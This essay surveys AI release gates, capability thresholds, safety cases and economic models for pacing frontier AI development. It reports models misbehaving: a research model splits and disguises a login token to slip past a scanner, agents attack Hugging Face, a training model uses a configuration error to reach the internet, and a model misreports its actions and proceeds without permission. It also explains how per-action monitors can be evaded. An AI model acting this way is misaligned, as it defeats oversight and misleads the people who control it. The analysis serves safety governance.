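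Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 and making the model harder to study. Two recent graduates published their own replica of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released it. The stages gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, but it couldn't withdraw a harmful version once it had published the weights. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let people use the model over the internet, so it could cut off their access.

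By 2025 OpenAI was calling its approach "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it argued that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It said its caution over GPT-2 had suited a different view, in which very capable AI arrives in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release before leaving the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which he considered an early example of iterative deployment. He also feared that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

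Another critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to push companies into giving AIs more autonomy and removing people from decisions once those people add nothing. If he is right, every stage of deployment could meet its own criteria while people gradually lose control. Checking only whether the last step caused an accident would not detect this, so the developer would need a separate limit on how much people depend on the system.

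### Capability thresholds and restricted releases

AI companies have tied many of their gates to capability, because acting only after an irreversible harm would be too late. They test whether a model *could* do something dangerous, and if it could, they require stronger safeguards before going on. Companies typically run these tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three companies' policies, found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment.

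OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", which trial and error handles worst. A "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that has one. A "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development too. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, OpenAI's top management, which also runs the business that would sell the model, accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

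In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers with similar tools found them. OpenAI took a mixed approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. A model reaches this level in either of two ways:

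- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from nothing more than a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the public would get Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. A small group of testers could use those abilities first, followed by people doing defensive work through the Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work by mistake.

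This restriction limits what people may do with the model more than who may use it. Members of the public use a model that has the dangerous abilities, and training and filters are meant to stop them from using those abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once, so much depends on the filters and on OpenAI noticing and blocking persistent users.

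The choice of test can also decide whether a model passes. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the hardest hacking tasks from the tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and left tempting targets in the surrounding system. With its protections off, Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in 29 percent of AISI's runs, so a gate that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have made Astra look much safer than it was.

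In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, dangerous models will arrive anyway, under the control of less careful people. But a gate that opens when rivals are close behind is weakest when companies have the most reason to hurry. It also cannot keep failures bounded, because the harm a model could do does not depend on who else is building one.

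### Why release is too late for the first gate

A release gate controls only what happens after release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, so no release gate would have applied to it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists several ways a powerful model could do harm before the public uses it. Thieves could steal its weights, or its developers could misuse it. It could copy itself off the company's computers, or speed up AI research until people could no longer monitor the work. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants developers to test models during training at regular intervals, whenever a listed capability appears, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. In 2025, the companies' policies set that factor at two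 for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that developers report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level at which they would have to stop. This buffer helps because tests can underestimate a model and capabilities may jump between tests.

After training, the company's own staff are usually the first to use a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts any release to certain users, including employees, or any use on real-world tasks as deployment. This step can also be staged. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model that entered the GitHub contest, and monitored that use. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The limited use revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, partly because older models gave up at obstacles and this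 one kept trying.

In one case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and a scanner blocked it because its command contained a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved every step. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the observed failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.

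OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, which did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and by July it had seen no serious evasion for several weeks.

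This is good evidence that a limited stage can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs will catch new kinds of failure, since OpenAI tested them on situations it already knew about. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every test that let models use tools.

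### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to industries where accidents can kill people. OpenAI's proposal would extend safety cases from deployment to training.

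Under a capability threshold, a developer can keep training unless a test finds something dangerous. A safety case requires the developer to stop training unless they can make a convincing argument for continuing.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how to train a model to behave, contain it and monitor it, but only during reinforcement learning, not when staff or customers later use it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, measure how often models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds for that rate at which work must stop. A serious alert should reach someone on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

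OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Unlike an aircraft maker, who can draw on decades of flights by similar aircraft, an AI developer has to argue about a model that will change during the training the argument is meant to justify.

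Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI wants approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that a single level of management does not hold all the vetoes. He also wants developers to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a barrier stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt gives the same warning about the model as a successful one and does less harm.

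People also disagree about what the safety case should have to prove. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that OpenAI starts from the assumption that training must happen and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should train a model only if it can guarantee that the model will not interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the possible damage and did pay, but not if a run might wreck the internet. His position is closer to how society treats other risky businesses, but it requires a developer to know the worst case, which OpenAI did not know in July.

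### Whether the gates held in 2026

A company can easily keep to a gate that doesn't block anything it wants to do, but several gates in 2026 did block things OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to do.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. Some of this followed from a framework OpenAI had set in advance, which required safeguards during development once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Much of the work on Astra stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved it to more secure computers. Monitoring also added roughly 20 percent to the computing costs of the work it covered.

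On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, for 11 days. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain.

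OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

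Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It later delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic said it had made this decision independently of any security incidents. If so, Anthropic stopped voluntarily even though it had dropped its pledge to pause, but it could choose not to stop next time.

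The clearest case of a gate stopping a product came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these problems in internal tests, before any customer had the model.

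OpenAI also gave up fairly little with this decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the model would not have been good for users, so the decision made sense commercially as well as for safety. It is unclear what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model if customers badly wanted it and a rival was ahead. The training pauses are better evidence that OpenAI will make a real sacrifice, but they began after agents had already escaped.

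OpenAI has since made the stages more formal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's progress into research, use by staff and use by the public, with a safety review before each advance. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring and allows no live internet access. Once staff use the model, it may access the internet, internal messages and code, so more depends on how the model behaves. OpenAI also says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but this would have helped little in July, when the company took days to learn of the problem.

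On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that every leading developer show that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross each in a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first check would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, and the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

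## How fast to proceed while the risks are still being learned

A gate determines whether developers may take the next step. Someone also has to decide how quickly to move from one step to the next, usually before anyone knows how dangerous the steps are.

Developers can learn how dangerous a technology is by scaling it up, which economists call learning by doing, or by holding it at its present level while they study it, which is learning by waiting. Scaling up may cause irreversible harm, and waiting delays any benefits the technology would bring. The planner deciding whether to start an irreversible project faced the same trade-off but chose only once, whereas a government that sets the pace of AI has to keep choosing as the evidence comes in.

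### Waiting for news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

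In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster is therefore some evidence that none is coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40.

A sector should switch once the extra output from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. If the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, it produces about 13 percent more after 20 years. In a sector where the damage would just cancel the output, the expected loss is about 11 percent of the old output a year, so the sector should switch by then. Where the damage would be twice the output, the expected loss is about 27 percent, so the sector should still wait. The most dangerous sectors should wait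 about 40 years.

If the new technology's lead grows by 1.8 points a year instead, the last sectors should wait almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and the long-run benefits are so large that a few years' delay is a small loss by comparison. When the possible damage is small, however, faster growth favours faster adoption.

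Companies that bear only part of the damage will switch to the technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at a different rate in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

They assume that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how much people use the technology. They argue that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that early use might teach people more or add to the risk. For irrecoverable failures, a bigger problem is that a disaster in the model hurts only the sectors using the technology. Keeping AI out of banks protects them in the model, but it wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that seized power from inside the company that built it. Everyone in the model also survives the disaster, so the model fits serious, lasting harms better than a disaster that ends the process.

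### Speed limits

Some harms may show up only in use, a possibility the economist Joshua Gans (2024) considers in a reply to Acemoglu and Lensman. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans thinks slowing AI makes no sense when people can't assess a harm without real deployment, such as whether AI will replace workers. Delay would then postpone both the benefits and what people could learn about the harm. But the argument weakens if a rollout is irreversible, because people may learn about the harm too late to do anything about it.

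*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that repeatedly decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. The firm can never scale back down. It learns both from scaling and from the passage of time, and it always knows at least as much as the regulator. But it is too eager to scale up, because it bears less than its share of the harm or takes more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how eager it is.

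Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator uses what she knows to work out how far she would scale the technology if she controlled it herself. The firm may scale up to that limit without paying anything, but may not exceed it. For example, she might let a company double the computing power it uses for training this year. She then raises the limit if the year's evidence is good and leaves it unchanged if the evidence is bad.

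Their first theorem is that no combination of taxes, subsidies and caps gives society a better expected outcome than the limit does in the worst case, taken over what the firm may learn and how eager it is. If the firm learns nothing the regulator doesn't know, the regulator can't do better than make the choice herself, and the limit holds the firm to that choice. If the firm learns more, it may decide to stay below the limit. Because the firm is more eager than society, news bad enough to hold it back would make society want to hold back too, so the firm's private knowledge can only help.

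The second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of levels. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace with something better. If she would want to replace the policy, a firm might scale up or hold back to influence the rule she adopts next.

A hard cap has another advantage over a tax when disasters are rare and extreme. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that each quiet period can make a firm just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. This can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes under a simple tax on research, whereas a cap stops the firm however optimistic it is.

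Even the best possible guarantee may be poor. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, her limit will be too high. She also maximizes expected value, which can make ruin nearly certain when people repeat a gamble that could end everything. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition. Firms don't always know more than outsiders, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

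### State hazard and step hazard

The pace of development affects both the danger and what people learn about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard accumulates for as long as a system exists, because each month gives it another chance to do harm. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger system, whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

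Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares them to the dangers of a mountain. A climber risks something on each day spent high up and something on each stretch of the climb. Climbing more slowly adds days but leaves the stretches the same. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Joshua Gans who defends learning by doing.)

Suppose operating a system carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, and advancing to the next one carries a fixed hazard of 0.10. Hazards add up, and a total of H gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. If the advance takes 12 months, the total is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, a probability of about 20 percent. If it takes 24 months, the total is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, or about 29 percent, so slowing down increases the risk in this example.

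A slower pace helps only if people use the time to improve their protection. If the slower schedule lets researchers halve both hazards, the total falls to 0.17, or about 16 percent. To break even, they would have to cut the hazards by about 35 percent. The case for a slower pace therefore depends on how much safety research achieves per month.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for each new level of AI. The deadline represents the threat that a rival would otherwise catch up. Most of the numbers come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

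The scenario begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the government can delay development by 12 months, for a total of 30. The ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is about 0.049 a month.

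Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times (log₂ 57). In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the companies devote all their compute to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (the product of the unrounded figures). That fits within 30 months, and would still fit if safety research were only 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), but below that level no policy can keep both promises.

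This minimum leaves no compute for building the stronger models. Gan therefore considers a policy that puts all compute into safety research for a year and then follows the original 18-month path. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the developer has four times as much, and work that would have taken half of its compute takes an eighth. The rest goes to more safety research. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

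| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year value of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare compute with customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent figure understates the disadvantages of the second policy. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the loss looks small only because the following 30 months are so productive. The model assumes that compute keeps growing throughout, but a company with no sales for two and a half years would have trouble paying for that growth.

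All of these figures are based on judgments rather than measurements. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's guess that careful regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, treating that reduction as the effect of a one-year pause.

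The learn-first policy also works only if the first year's research, done on the weakest model, still protects people from the strongest. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI grew more capable, the policy would fail even if research were as productive as assumed. A monthly ceiling on the hazard is also weak protection by itself, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

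The two promises depend on each other whatever the particular numbers are. A government that sets both a strict ceiling and a short deadline is betting that safety research will work well enough to meet both, whether or not it has any evidence for that.

### When to slow down

A pause may reduce risk at one time and increase it at another. In Gan's simplest case, a short pause lowers the total hazard by about

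m × A − w

for each month it lasts. Here m is the fraction by which a month's research reduces later hazards, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running. At the start of the scenario, with safety research at its usual level, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development proceeds and becomes negative shortly before month 16 of 18. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

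The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan finds that this can be right. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to begin a year-long pause is just after month 9. Pausing then cuts the risk from 75 to 27 percent, while pausing at once would cut it to 30 percent. On these numbers, the decision to pause affects the risk much more than the exact timing does.

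Waiting for clear signs of danger is riskier than that comparison suggests, because three-quarters of the hazard in the full-speed scenario falls in the last three months. The monthly hazard passes the promised ceiling soon after month 13, so a pause that begins later comes too late to prevent the breach.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, a rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research would then raise it by about 5 percentage points. A rule that makes companies do their research with older models would raise it by about 17 points, because this rule adds time mainly at the end, when the models are most dangerous.

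### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project followed in August with four options for the United States:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all compute serving customers;
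- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which independent assessors would estimate.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The publication rule in the second option helps because a company has little reason to do capabilities research if it has to give the results to its competitors. The project prefers the fourth option, if governments can carry it out well, because it slows companies only when they are taking too much risk and rewards them for choosing safer methods.

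It acknowledges that the cap is very high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. It also warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The estimates would be the weakest part, because assessors have no record of past takeovers to check them against, and two honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten.

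In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By Gan's summary, the essay argues that slowing capability gains could give safety work another year or two, and that today's models make such work far more productive than it was a few years ago. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

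Evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing, but their presence does not slow the company down. The companies themselves decided on the pauses of August to October, although OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* had argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

Some people want governments to prepare without slowing AI development yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the assumption that making AI safer means slowing it down. They would avoid overregulating in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if it becomes clear that regulation is needed. This is cheap and hard to object to, and every pacing proposal would need the same ability. But if most of the danger arrives in a few months at the end, the need for regulation may become clear too late.

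### Wildavsky's case for taking risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest case against excessive caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies become safer by taking risks. He objected to allowing a trial only after someone has shown that it will do no harm. People who require this want trial without error, he argued, and so they miss what they would have learned from the errors.

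Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, in which people predict a harm and prevent it, with resilience, in which they recover from harms they did not predict. Most predicted dangers never occur, and many real ones surprise everybody, so a society that spends heavily on prevention may have less money, knowledge and practice for dealing with the dangers that do occur. Prevention also blocks technologies that would have reduced older dangers. A government that banned a new drug because it killed a few patients might leave many more to die of the disease. He accepted anticipation where people could predict a danger reliably and knew how to prevent it.

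The events of 2026 give him some support, since staff use of a model at OpenAI revealed behaviour that tests had missed, and OpenAI's public failure led Anthropic to discover its own breaches. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack was also survivable and people learned a lot from it.

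However, Wildavsky's argument for resilience applies only to errors that a society survives, so it can't justify risking a failure that would leave nobody able to recover.

Wildavsky's argument is a strong objection to keeping AI in the laboratory until someone proves it safe, but a much weaker objection to slowing the arrival of stronger models. People learn from the number and variety of trials, and they can run many trials on the systems they already have. If a company takes two years instead of one to build its next model, people get twice as long to use the current model, make small mistakes with it and correct them. The AI Futures Project's first option would put *more* compute into ordinary use.

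### What delay costs

Delay does harm if AI would have cured diseases or made poor people richer in the meantime. Rules can also discourage useful work before they take effect. Gans cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a legal change threatened to extend product liability.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. If failure would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average (0.0075 × 8 billion = 60 million), even without counting future generations. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough to offset the year's delay.

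So if a year of delay reduces a risk of extinction even modestly, it is worth giving up a great deal of benefit. But if it doesn't reduce the risk, those 60 million people die with no gain in safety. We can't tell which is true from the size of the stakes. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, or that safety research done now will be useless later, can reasonably oppose any delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose work Gan discusses, add that faster development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous, for example because the world remains exposed to pandemics that better technology would prevent.

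### Rivals who do not slow down

A careful developer who slows down may simply let a careless one get there first. Suppose the leader runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed and 10 percent at a slower pace, while a rival who overtook it would run a 40 percent risk. If the chance of being overtaken is r, the total risk at the slower pace is

(1 − r) × 10% + r × 40% = 10% + 30% × r.

Slowing down reduces the risk only if r is below one in three. Unlike Wildavsky's argument, this one gets stronger when failure is irrecoverable, because a catastrophe caused by the rival would end the leader's chances too.

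It limits how much the leader should slow down, and Gan's deadline represents this limit. The leader may be able to slow down more than it seems. The AI Futures Project points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and fewer good methods to steal.

A developer can also make some progress on safety without giving up any of its lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that taking extra compute for safety from customers, and using it most heavily early on, would cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new model. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, it would fall to 14 percent. These figures rest on the same kind of guesswork, and 51 percent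 is still terrible. But because this approach delays no model, fear of a rival does not excuse a company from adopting it.

Going further requires the rival to slow down too. Each side would have a reason to accept a shared limit if both believed that the winner was likely to lose control of what it had built, and if each could check that the other was keeping to the limit. Companies competing for customers have no such reason, because the winner keeps the market. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and prepare ways to verify them. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence". A limit on both sides would greatly weaken the argument about rivals, but a government that thinks the risk is small will see little reason to accept a limit.
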